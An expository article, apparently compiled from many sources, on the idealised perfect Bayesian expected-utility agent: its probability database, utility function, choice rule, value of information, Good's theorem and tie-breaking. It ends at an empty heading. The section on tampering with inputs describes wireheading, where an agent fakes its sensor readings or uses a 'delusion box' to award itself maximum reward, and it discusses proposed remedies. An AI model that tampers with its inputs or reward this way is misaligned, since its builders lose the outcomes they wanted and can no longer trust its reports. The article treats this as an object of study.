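# The perfect Bayesian expected-utility agent: its parts and the case for its optimality

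## What is a perfect Bayesian agent made of?

A perfect Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It assigns a probability to every possibility and revises those probabilities as it makes observations. It also has a fixed utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that are better by the agent's own standard. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *Expected utility agent*, Yudkowsky and alexei give the example of an action with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 20, a 25% chance of one worth 35 and a 25% chance of one worth 45, which has an expected utility of 30.

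"Perfect" means that the agent has unlimited memory, finishes any computation before it has to act, and never miscalculates. It can still be ignorant, and if its evidence is thin or misleading, its probabilities will fit the world badly and it will act on them anyway. Its aims need not be good either, so it could be an altruist, an egoist or a collector of paperclips.

The claim is that no other agent has higher expected utility than a perfect Bayesian agent when both are judged by the same probabilities and utility function. The exceptions are gerrymandered cases, which are contrived to reward or punish one kind of agent for being that kind.

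Theorists of this agent know that nobody can build it. In *Optimal Agents*, a talk that sets out one of the fullest versions of the idea, Hay (2005) defends the idealisation by arguing that if nobody can solve a problem with unlimited computing power, nobody can solve it at all. Yudkowsky (2015) compares a close relative of the agent to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, which is unrealistic but which students must be able to picture before they can understand harder cases.

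### Origins

The idea developed in three steps before anyone applied it to machines. In the 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to use a person's preferences among bets to measure how strongly they hold their beliefs and how much they value different outcomes. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from lotteries with known probabilities and proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. In 1954, Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that the probabilities are known. He began with a set of states of the world and a set of consequences, defined an act as a rule that assigns a consequence to each state, and derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts.

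These results describe behaviour. *Ideal agent*, a note by the research group Dovetail, makes this point about von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which covers a collection of separate choices and leaves open what goes on inside the chooser. The perfect Bayesian agent has probabilities and utilities as internal working parts, and it is defined to maximise expected utility.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed a famous version of this agent, AIXI, which considers every computable environment and maximises a reward signal. Hay's thesis *Optimal agents* (2005) treated AIXI as one application of a broader theory in which the agent may pursue anything that a utility function can score. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later described an "optimal Bayesian agent" in a 2014 book. According to *Introspective Bayes*, an online essay against the idea, Bostrom's agent starts with a probability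 for each possible world that a computer program's output can describe, and gives simpler worlds higher probabilities.

Authors divide the agent into different parts. Dovetail lists a representation of values, a world model and planning. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) builds AIXI from Bayesian probability, a preference for simple hypotheses and expected-utility maximisation. Neither lists the channels to the outside world separately, although much depends on them. A fuller list has a probability database, a utility function, an input system, an output system and a choice rule that joins them.

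### The probability database

The probability database stores the agent's probabilities for every possibility it considers, before and after each observation. Philosophers more often use the term "credence function", as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does, for much the same thing. The database can be pictured as a table with a row for each possible world. A possible world is a complete account of how things might be, including how the environment would respond to anything the agent might do. The environment is whatever receives the agent's actions and gives the agent its observations.

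The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it has observed anything. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) states the usual conditions: the agent has a countable class of world-models and gives each a weight greater than zero, and the weights add up to one. To predict what will happen next, the agent takes the weighted average of all the models' predictions.

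Learning depends on conditional probability. The probability of a world w given an observation o, written P(w | o), is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of o. One can also reach the probability that both hold from the other side, by multiplying the prior probability of w by the probability that w gives to o. Putting the second expression into the first yields Bayes' rule:

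P(w | o) = P(o | w) × P(w) / P(o)

The denominator P(o) is the sum of P(o | w) × P(w) over all the worlds in the database, so the new probabilities still add up to one. Conditioning means using this rule to replace each world's probability with its probability given what the agent has observed.

A Bayesian agent's probabilities can change slowly. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers a source that emits a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2. It produces the sequence 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128. Suppose the agent's only other hypothesis is a source that emits both digits equally often, which produces the same sequence with probability 0.125, and the agent began with even odds. After three observations, it gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.128 / 0.253, or about 0.51, barely above the initial 0.5. After ten observations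 containing eight 1s, the same calculation gives about 0.87.

Under this rule, a world with a prior probability of zero keeps it for ever, because every later probability is a multiple of the prior one. This is why each weight must be positive. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* also notes that the updated weights do not depend on the agent's policy, the complete rule that determines which action follows each possible history. The world-models make different predictions about how the environment responds to an action, but not about which action the agent will choose, so the choice itself is not evidence for one model over another.

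The same rule applies when the world changes between observations. In *The Bayesian Agent* (royf, 2012), the agent first works out the probability of each present state from its earlier observations. It then multiplies each probability by the probability that the state would produce the latest observation, and divides each result by their total.

Bayes' rule does not supply the prior. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, consider it a failing of the whole Bayesian approach that it starts with a prior and cannot describe how anyone forms one. This is a large omission because Bayesian inference does little to constrain an agent's eventual beliefs without a penalty on complexity, as Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Standard agent properties*. AIXI includes such a penalty by treating each hypothesis as a computer program and giving a program of length n bits a weight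 of 2 to the power −n, so every additional bit halves the weight. But this is one particular choice of prior, and the definition of a perfect Bayesian agent requires a prior but allows any, however eccentric.

### The utility function

The utility function is a fixed rule that gives every outcome a number. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a utility function can express any preferences that are complete (for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). It can also express the preferences behind a set of rules and provides a way to settle conflicts among those rules.

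A ranking alone would not be enough, because the agent has to trade a better outcome against a more probable one. Hay's toy example is a robot that looks for pets and has two actions available:

| | Spider | Nothing | Cat | Turtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of finding it | −10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Chance under action 1 | 40% | none | none | 60% |
| Chance under action 2 | 5% | 15% | 80% | none |

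The expected utility is 2 for action 1 and 3.5 for action 2, so the robot takes action 2, even though only action 1 can produce a turtle, the best outcome.

The numbers have no natural unit and no natural zero. If one doubles every utility in the table and adds 3, the two totals become 7 and 10, and the robot makes the same choice as before. The same holds for any positive multiplier and any added constant, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two rooms is warmer. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter. If the turtle's utility rises from 10 to 100, the ranking of the four outcomes stays the same, but action 1 now has an expected utility of 56 and the robot switches to it.

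The database and the utility function are separate. Any prior can go with any utility function, and either can change without the other. An outcome does not become more probable because the agent would score it highly, and the agent does not discount an observation because it is unwelcome. The agent combines the two only when it multiplies probabilities by utilities to evaluate an action. This separation makes it possible to compare two agents with different beliefs by the same standard of success, or two agents with the same beliefs and different aims.

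### Inputs, outputs and the choice rule

At each time step, the output system carries out one action from a fixed list, and the input system then delivers an observation. The sequence of actions and observations so far is the history. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the standard picture, in which a character, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. The boundary between player and game is sharp, and nothing in the game can directly alter Alexei's mind. Real agents have no such boundary, which limits how far the ideal applies to them.

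Inside that boundary, Hay defines an agent as a function from the inputs received so far to the next output, regardless of what machinery computes it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* likewise distinguishes the abstract agent function from the program that implements it, and adds that the function may return an empty action while the program is still computing. The distinction hardly matters for a perfect agent, because its computation takes no time.

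Hay then scores whole agents. The expected utility of an agent is the sum, over all possible effects on the world, of the utility of the effect times the probability of the effect given that this agent is the one acting. An optimal agent is one for which no other agent has a higher total. The calculation needs

- the utility of each effect,
- the probability of each next input, given the history and the latest output,
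- the probability of each effect, given the complete record of inputs and outputs.

The agent needs the last item because it must infer what happened in the world from its record of inputs and outputs. Hay notes that the agent can check its predictions of inputs at every step and learn from its errors, but it generally has no direct access to effects, so it can't check its inferences about them in the same way. Two agents could predict every future observation equally well and still disagree about what they had achieved.

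The choice rule combines the parts. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, given everything it has observed so far, and breaks ties by a fixed order. Hay shows that if the agent also accounts for its own later choices, this step-by-step rule picks out the same agents as the definition that scores whole agents. In effect, the agent decides before its first action how it will respond to every sequence of inputs it might receive.

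### What the utility function may be about

So far "outcome" has stood for whatever the utility function scores. The theory leaves that open, and the choice has large effects on behaviour.

The simplest option is a reward signal. Part of each observation is a number, and the utility of a life is the sum of those numbers. AIXI works this way, as does most reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. This is technically convenient because the agent can read its score directly from its inputs instead of having to infer hidden effects.

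A broader option is to define utility over the whole history of actions and observations. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, an online post, examines an earlier proposal of this kind and finds it only a little better than reward. The utility function can penalise actions that look like cheating, because the history includes actions, but the agent will exploit any gap in the penalties.

The third option is to score the state of the world itself. Hay illustrates it with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent sees and controls only patches of the board, but its utility is the number of gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid) on the whole board. It therefore has to form beliefs about the parts it cannot see.

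### Tampering with the inputs

Hay's simplest example is a thermostat. The agent switches a heater on and off, and it loses utility in proportion to the square of the gap between the room's temperature and a set value. Hay assumes a perfect thermometer, so the reading always equals the room's temperature. If an agent built on that assumption could also reach the thermometer, it would calculate that warming the bulb was as good as warming the room, and warming the bulb would probably be easier.

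Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau turned this worry into a formal argument in 2011, which Hibbard recounts. They gave the agent access to a "delusion box", a device that can replace each observation with any other before the agent receives it. An agent that maximises reward can set the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. If the agent assigns probability P to the box existing, using it is worth at least P. Suppose that in a world with the box, the agent would average a reward of 0.7 without using it. Declining to use the box is then worth at most 0.7 × P + (1 − P), since the agent can average at most 1 in a world without it. Using the box is therefore better once P passes about 0.77, and exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1.

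Hibbard cautions that these arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. They are still hard to dismiss, because they rely on nothing specific to AIXI and work with any prior and any honest average below 1. Ring and Orseau conclude the same about agents that seek a goal defined by their observations and agents that seek to predict their next observation correctly. Agents that seek knowledge are the exception, and do not consistently choose the box.

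The behaviour is often called wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their own brains through a wire. It is rational, because the agent is doing as well as it can by its own utility function. Hay illustrates this with an agent that knows the true laws of its environment and maximises reward. Ignorance cannot explain its behaviour, yet Hay still denies that it is optimal by the standards of its builders, who wanted the things the reward was supposed to track.

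Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility in two stages. The agent first infers a model of the environment from its history, then applies the utility function to that model's states. If the history leaves the state uncertain, the utility of the history is the average utility of the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he values their condition as he models it rather than any present sight or sound of them.

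His main example has an environment of three variables, each true or false. The agent can observe two of them and scores 1 whenever it matches the hidden third. The variables usually run through a fixed cycle of seven configurations, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the opposite value. The agent can also overwrite both of its readings with values it chooses, which is a simple version of the delusion box. Its expected score is 0.5 if it has no idea of the hidden value and 0.9 if it is 90% sure. The agent leaves its readings alone because overwriting them would hide the occasional departures from the cycle, which would make its estimate of the hidden variable less accurate and lower its expected score.

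The agent has an incentive to keep its estimates accurate only while it has more to learn. Hibbard concedes that in a fully deterministic environment, further observation adds no value once the agent has an accurate model. He also concedes that he argues from examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents. Unlike the perfect Bayesian agent, his agent uses only the single most probable model. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* avoids this by scoring each candidate world-program together with the agent's actions, then averaging the scores over all programs.

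*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows more generally that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world, and not on what its own tampering does to its observations. An agent that maximises reward, by contrast, has a strong incentive to do so. The paper distinguishes this direct tampering from a subtler kind, in which an agent that is still learning its utility function steers the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy. A perfect Bayesian agent cannot do this because its utility function is fixed from the start.

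A utility function that scores the world instead of the agent's inputs is hard to write, because it has to pick out the things it scores inside a model that the agent has yet to learn. Hibbard imagines a function that gives 1 when a certain John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. It works only if something in the learned model matches the description of John Smith and something else matches the description of his health. The designer can supply the model in advance for a game like chess, and knows enough about the physical world to write descriptions that will probably match something in the learned model. Hibbard holds that one cannot define a model-based utility function with no knowledge of the environment at all, and he doubts that the other kinds fare any better.

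## How does it get from an observation to an action?

Whatever its utility function scores, a perfect Bayesian agent repeats the same cycle at every time step:

1. The input system delivers an observation.
2. The agent conditions on it, which gives every world in the probability database a new probability.
3. Using the new probabilities, the agent calculates the expected utility of each available action.
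4. The output system carries out the action with the highest expected utility.
5. The agent records the observation and the action in its history.

Step 2 applies Bayes' rule with the history written in. Let h be the history so far, a the agent's latest action and o the observation that follows it. The new probability of a world w is

P(w | h, a, o) = P(o | w, h, a) × P(w | h) / P(o | h, a)

The formula includes the action because what the agent observes usually depends on what it has just done, but P(w | h) leaves it out because the choice itself is not evidence about w.

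For step 3, if no further choices will follow, the expected utility of an action is

EU(a | h) = Σ P(w | h) × U(a, w)

where Σ means the sum over all worlds w, and U(a, w) is the utility of the outcome that the action would have in that world.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that conditioning is a further principle, separate from the definition of conditional probability. The definition relates probabilities that an agent holds at a single moment, while conditioning says how they should change when evidence arrives. The perfect agent conditions, by definition, on everything it has observed.

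### One decision with numbers

Suppose a closed box is either good (H1), with prior probability 0.6, or bad (H2), with prior probability 0.4. Opening a good box gains 10 units of utility, opening a bad one loses 12, and leaving the box closed gives 0. With no further evidence, opening has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, which is greater than 0, so the agent opens the box.

Now suppose the agent can first run a test that shows a green or a red light. A good box produces green with probability 0.8 and a bad box with probability 0.3. The overall probability of green is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, and Bayes' rule gives

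P(H1 | green) = 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8

P(H1 | red) = 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.3

After green, opening is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6, so the agent opens the box. After red, opening is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 12 = −5.4, so the agent leaves it, which is worth 0. The expected utility of testing first is therefore 0.6 × 5.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.36. That is 2.16 more than opening the box untested, so the agent would run the test if doing so reduced its utility by less than 2.16.

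This amount comes entirely from the cases where the light is red, because after green the agent does what it would have done anyway. With probability 0.28 the box is bad and the light is red, and the agent avoids a loss of 12. With probability 0.12 the box is good and the light is red, and the agent misses a gain of 10. The expected benefit is 0.28 × 12 − 0.12 × 10 = 3.36 − 1.2 = 2.16. The test is therefore worth buying even though it makes the agent worse off in 12% of cases.

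*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of information in the same way, as the best expected utility available with a signal minus the best available without it. A signal that cannot change the decision has no value, as a tutorial slide titled *Value-of-Information* also states. If opening a bad box lost the agent only 2 instead of 12, the agent would open the box even after a red light, since 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6. The test would then be worth nothing, even though it would change the agent's probabilities as much as before.

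### What the agent has to remember

Step 5 keeps adding to the history, but the agent rarely needs the whole record. As royf shows, the agent's current probabilities for the state of the world preserve everything in past observations that bears on that state and discard the rest. Statisticians call such a summary a minimal sufficient statistic. Suppose the agent tests the box twice, and the two results are independent given whether the box is good. H1 ends up with a probability of 0.53 whether the results are green then red or red then green, so an agent that kept only this number would choose as well as one that remembered the order. The exception is an agent whose utility function depends on the past itself. If the function adds up rewards, for instance, the agent also needs to keep a running total.

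If the world can change between observations, the probability that the agent gives each possible new state w′, before it conditions on the next observation, is

P(w′ | h, a) = Σ P(w | h) × P(w′ | w, a)

summing over the old states w. Suppose a good box has a 10% chance of going bad each day, and a bad one stays bad. A day after a green light, the probability that the box is good has fallen from 0.8 to 0.72, and opening it is worth 3.84 instead of 5.6. Opening breaks even at a probability of 12/22, or about 0.545. After four days without another test the probability is 0.525, and the agent leaves a box that it would have opened at once on the day of the test.

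royf gives the example of a rover on Mars. Its engineers know the planet's gravity when they design it, but the rover has to measure the wind after it lands. If the prior covers how quickly the wind tends to change, it also determines how long the rover can wait before measuring again.

### Looking several steps ahead

When more choices will follow, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards, which depends in turn on what it will have observed by then. The agent handles this by working backwards from the end. Let V(h) be the best expected utility available after history h, and Q(h, a) the expected utility of taking action a now and choosing optimally from then on:

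Q(h, a) = Σ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o), summing over the possible observations o

V(h) = the highest Q(h, a) of any available action a

At the final step, the agent has no choices left, so V(h) is the probability-weighted average utility of the possible worlds. The agent then works backward to the present, alternately averaging over observations and maximising over actions. *Making decisions* (2025), a textbook chapter, gives this method's traditional name, "averaging out and folding back". Engineers know the method's equations as the Bellman optimality equations. *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (Ortega, 2010) builds up to them from Savage's axioms.

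Let the agent buy up to two tests of the box (which no longer decays), at a cost of 0.05 each. The calculation begins with the second test:

- If the first light was green, a second green would raise the probability of a good box to 0.91, and a red would lower it to 0.53, just under the break-even point. Testing again and opening only after a second green is worth 5.68, or 5.63 after the fee. Opening at once is worth 5.6, so the agent tests again.
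- If the first light was red, even a green would raise the probability only to 0.53. The agent would leave the box whatever the second test showed, so it doesn't buy one.

The first test is therefore worth 0.6 × 5.63 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.05, or about 3.33, compared with 1.2 for opening immediately. If each test subtracted 0.1 instead of 0.05, the agent would still run the first test but would never run the second.

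The agent needs no separate drive to explore. Gathering information is one of its available actions, and the recursion already counts the benefits, because it takes the maximum over later actions separately for each possible observation. The agent will therefore sometimes take an action that looks bad by itself. Suppose a box is equally likely to be good, worth 10 if opened, or bad, worth −12. Opening it has an expected value of −1, so the agent leaves a single box closed. If there are two boxes of the same kind, opening the first shows whether to open the second. This plan is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, so the agent opens the first box.

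Planning ahead in this way takes a great deal of computation. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, a plan for ten steps has to cover 10^20 complete histories. Ortega names the prohibitive amount of computation as one of the two major problems of the classical theory, though it doesn't limit an agent with unlimited computing power.

### Good's theorem

In the examples so far, a free test never lowered the agent's expected utility. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally. If an agent conditions on what it learns and maximises expected utility, making a free observation before choosing has at least as high an expected utility as choosing straight away.

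Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts it. A horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and much more evidence. If each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, why should a gambler prefer to bet on the one based on more evidence?

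The proof takes a few lines. For each act j and each possible result k of the observation, let

f(j, k) = Σ P(w) × P(k | w) × U(j, w)

Here f(j, k) is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is k. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all results, so its expected utility is the largest sum of f(j, k) over k that any single act gives. An agent that observes first can pick a different act for each result, so it gets the largest f(j, k) for each k, summed over all k. For each result, the largest f(j, k) is at least as large as the value for the act that was best overall. The same inequality holds for the sums, which proves the theorem.

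In the case of the box, the terms are:

| | Green | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 3.36 | −2.16 | 1.2 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act for each result | 3.36 | 0 | 3.36 |

The two ways of choosing are equally good only if one act is at least as good as every other after every result with positive probability. Otherwise, looking first is strictly better.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the proof to setting taxes. A government that wants the highest total income can impose one tax regime on the whole country or choose the best regime for each state. The tailored scheme does at least as well in every state, and everyone lives in exactly one state, so it does at least as well overall. Ahmed and Salow also stress that the theorem guarantees an improvement only in expectation, calculated from the agent's probabilities before it looks, so an observation can still mislead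 the agent.

There is also a geometrical proof, which *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) states in one line. It uses a graph of the best available expected utility against p, the probability that the box is good. The graph is flat at 0 up to the break-even point, then rises along 22p − 12, so it bends only upwards. A straight line between two points on such a graph never passes below it. The test splits a probability of 0.6 into 0.8 and 0.3, which average 0.6 when weighted by the chances of green and red. At 0.6, the line joining the points for 0.3 and 0.8 is at 3.36, while the graph is at 1.2. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey drew much the same graph in an unpublished note in the 1920s. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, as Torsell shows.

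The geometrical version shows that the theorem needs few assumptions. Skyrms proves it for any change of belief in which the agent's present probability for a claim, given that its later probability for the claim will be some number, equals that number. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, had extended Good's result to evidence that makes a claim more probable without making it certain. The theorem also holds over many steps. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves that new information never has negative value when the agent chooses all its later actions optimally, as the recursion assumes.

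### When the theorem applies

Information is "free" only if getting it uses up nothing of value, including time and opportunities. Skyrms also warns about applying the theorem repeatedly. If free information were always available and the agent could always postpone its decision, an agent that never turned down information would never act. The theorem compares choosing now with choosing after an observation, so it doesn't apply to an agent that never chooses.

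The observation must also leave the situation as it was. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to check that it is dry, so it is already used up when it is needed.

The agent must be certain that it will condition correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him condition on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly but then picks the worst act. Both have reason to refuse free information. Ulysses does too, because he expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe. An agent that knows it is a perfect Bayesian has no such reason to refuse.

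Good also assumed that the agent assigns a single probability to each event. Some philosophers allow a range of probabilities instead, and *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2015) shows that the theorem does not hold for such agents under the plausible decision rules available. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists further requirements, including that the agent's acts do not change the probabilities of the states. Games can violate this requirement, and extra information can then lower a player's expected utility.

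The most disputed condition is that the possible observations exclude one another. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with 60 positions and no markings. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand points only to within one position, so if it points at 53, they learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Before looking, they can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or for a similar bet on even. Each bet has a one-half chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. But after a glance at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so the person buys the bet on even and loses. If the hand is at an even position, they buy the bet on odd and lose. Looking therefore always loses them 60 cents, and they can work this out beforehand.

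The example depends on an observer who cannot tell exactly what evidence the glance has provided. An observer who knew that the evidence was "52, 53 or 54" could infer that the hand points at 53, the only position that produces it. Ahmed and Salow argue that human perception may well leave people uncertain about their evidence in this way. A perfect Bayesian agent does not have this uncertainty, because its input system delivers one definite observation from a known list, and the agent conditions on having received it.

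Ahmed and Salow offer a principle that holds even for the clock: an agent should make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. The proof is simpler than Good's, because this adds options without removing any. The agent doesn't have to learn anything. A device that opened the box on green and kept it shut on red would be worth 3.36 to an agent that never saw the light.

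### Schwarz's counterexamples

Wolfgang Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes four cases in which an agent does better to stay uninformed. The simplest is *Crime Novel*, which he adapts from Bradley and Steele. A reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography prefers the novel for its suspense. A plot summary would reveal the villain and make the biography the better choice, so the reader is right to refuse the summary.

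This is a counterexample to the slogan that free information never hurts, but it violates a condition Skyrms had already made explicit, that the acts available after the observation are equivalent to those available before. The agent's procedure still handles this case. If the utility function assigns value to suspense, the recursion includes the lost suspense among the consequences of reading the summary, and the agent declines to read it.

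Schwarz's other cases involve someone who has predicted the agent's behaviour. Two of them assume causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about:

- In *Rain*, the agent will choose a black or a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, and $2 in the white box if she did not. The agent thinks each equally likely. Without looking, it takes the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that she foresaw this and takes the black box, which beforehand has an expected payoff of only 50 cents.
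- In *Middle Knowledge*, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever box she thinks the agent would take with no evidence favouring either. Someone else has seen where the money is and offers a note naming the box, which the agent considers 90% reliable. The agent expects $1 if it ignores the note, and only 90 cents if it reads the note and follows it.

The last case, *Newcomb Revelation*, challenges evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by how good its outcomes are likely to be given that the agent performs it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with $1,000 in plain view. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take it alone. In Schwarz's version, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor takes this offer into account. An agent that looks will take both boxes whatever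 it sees, so looking is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should therefore not look. Skyrms uses the same case to show that Good's theorem fails under that theory.

Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for the most general form of causal decision theory, but Schwarz finds his argument unconvincing. Much of their disagreement is about what counts as the observation. In *Rain*, the agent is misled by knowing that it has looked at the weather, although the weather itself gives it no information about the boxes. Good's proof has no term for the agent's knowledge that it has looked.

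Schwarz revises the proof to address this gap. His version requires that the probability of each answer does not depend on the agent's choices, which rules out *Rain* and *Newcomb Revelation*. It also requires, roughly, that an act is as likely to yield a given utility when the agent knows the answer as when the same answer is true but the agent doesn't know it, which rules out *Crime Novel*. *Middle Knowledge* violates one more assumption, that choosing without information is worth exactly as much as the best available act. An agent with no idea which box it would pick values each at 50 cents, but it expects to get $1 because the psychologist has put the money in the box it will choose.

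## What does it do when several actions are equally good, or none is best?

The choice rule determines what the agent does only if one action has a higher expected utility than all the others. If opening a bad box loses 15 units instead of 12, opening the box untested has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0, the same as leaving it closed.

The designer lists the actions in a fixed order, and when several tie for best, the agent takes the one that comes first. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) write this as a test, which an action passes if it is worth strictly more than every action above it on the list and at least as much as every action below it. With a finite list, exactly one action passes, so the agent is a definite function from histories to actions. Without such an order, one prior and one utility function would describe a family of agents.

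The tie-breaking order normally does not lower the agent's expected utility. The recursion gives this history and all earlier ones the same values whichever tied action the agent takes. Leike and Hutter call the choice "irrelevant".

Detecting a tie is harder than breaking one. A computer that calculates two expected utilities to more and more decimal places will eventually find any difference between them, but if they are equal, it can never confirm this by adding more digits. Leike and Hutter avoid the problem by accepting a policy that comes within a small margin of the best, so near-ties don't have to be resolved. A perfect Bayesian agent doesn't need this margin because it finishes every computation.

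*Making decisions* recommends choosing at random instead, giving each tied action the same probability. This loses no expected utility either, since any mixture of actions worth 0 is also worth 0. One of the textbook's reasons is that randomising limits the damage from small errors in the utilities. If the loss from the bad box is really 14, opening is worth 0.4, and an agent that always leaves tied boxes misses all of it. An agent that tosses a coin misses 0.2 on average. But if the loss is really 16, the coin-tosser loses 0.2 on average and the other agent loses nothing. Randomising halves the largest possible loss, but if the two errors are equally likely, the average loss is the same. The textbook's other reason, that an opponent may try to predict the agent, is more important.

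### Total indifference

An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes faces a tie at every step. If it can break ties in any way, it can take any sequence of actions and still maximise its expected utility. Ngo makes this point in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) while arguing that coherence rules out very little behaviour. An AI Impacts essay gives the similar example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which could be indifferent between all outcomes.

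Ngo considers excluding preferences with too much indifference, but objects that someone would then have to judge how much is too much. He later added that he was no longer confident in the two definitions of coherence he had used. The point about indifference doesn't depend on those definitions, because it follows directly from the choice rule.

A fixed order for breaking ties removes this difficulty. A totally indifferent agent with a fixed order always takes the first available action on its list, so an agent that varies its actions while its options stay the same cannot be this kind of agent. AI Impacts also points out that the creature might have a utility function that rewards exactly the twitches it makes, and a fixed order doesn't rule that out.

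### Two meanings of "lexicographic"

"Lexicographic" means "like a dictionary", and writers on choice use it for two procedures. One ranks tied actions by the dictionary order of their names. In the tied case above, "leave" comes before "open", so the agent leaves the box. If the designer had called the second action "break the seal", the agent would have opened the box. The result is arbitrary because the names contain no information about the outcomes.

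The other procedure compares actions by a second criterion whenever they tie on the first, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letters only if their first letters match. This second criterion can contain information about the outcomes.

The difference matters when the agent gives a possible state a probability of zero. Suppose a box might also contain a trap, and the agent can open it by hand or with tongs:

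| | Good box | Bad box | Trapped box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| By hand | 10 | −12 | −1,000 |
| With tongs | 10 | −12 | 0 |

Both actions have an expected utility of 1.2. "By hand" comes first alphabetically, so the agent opens the box by hand. This action is dominated, because tongs are never worse and are much better if there is a trap. Maximising expected utility therefore does not guarantee that an agent avoids dominated actions. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) treats this as a defect of the standard theory. It also points out a related defect, which is that the usual definition of conditional probability does not cover events of probability zero. If the agent found a trap, updating by Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

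The simplest remedy is a prior that gives every possibility a positive probability. If the probability of a trap is one in a million, opening by hand loses an extra 0.001 on average, so the agent uses the tongs. AIXI's prior gives a positive probability to every environment in its class. No prior can do this for uncountably many possibilities, such as all the exact points where a dart might land, because only countably many of them can have a positive probability. Blume and colleagues also find a ban on zero probabilities too restrictive for game theory, since a theory with that ban could not describe an equilibrium in which each player is certain what the other will do.

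One proposal is to replace the single probability distribution with a ranked list of them, called a lexicographic probability system. Suppose a die can land on a face, an edge or a corner. The first distribution gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6, the second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12, and the third gives each of the eight corners 1/8. The agent calculates the expected utility of each action under the first distribution, and consults the next one only if there is a tie. An edge is infinitely less likely than a face, but the agent still takes it into account.

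For the trapped box, the second distribution could give the trap a probability of 1. Both ways of opening the box score 1.2 under the first distribution. Under the second, opening by hand scores −1,000 and opening with tongs scores 0, so the agent uses the tongs. This works in general if every state has a positive probability under at least one distribution in the list. An action that dominates another scores at least as well under every distribution, and strictly better under the earliest distribution that gives a positive probability to a state where it does better.

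The drawback is that a single ordinary number can no longer represent how good an action is. Suppose one bet pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1, and another pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. An agent that values money linearly prefers the first bet if v is more than 1 and the second if v is 1 or less, so no v makes the two bets equally good. Values can have the same structure, with any amount of one good outranking every amount of another. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989), by the same three authors, surveys theories of this type.

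### Agents that predict each other

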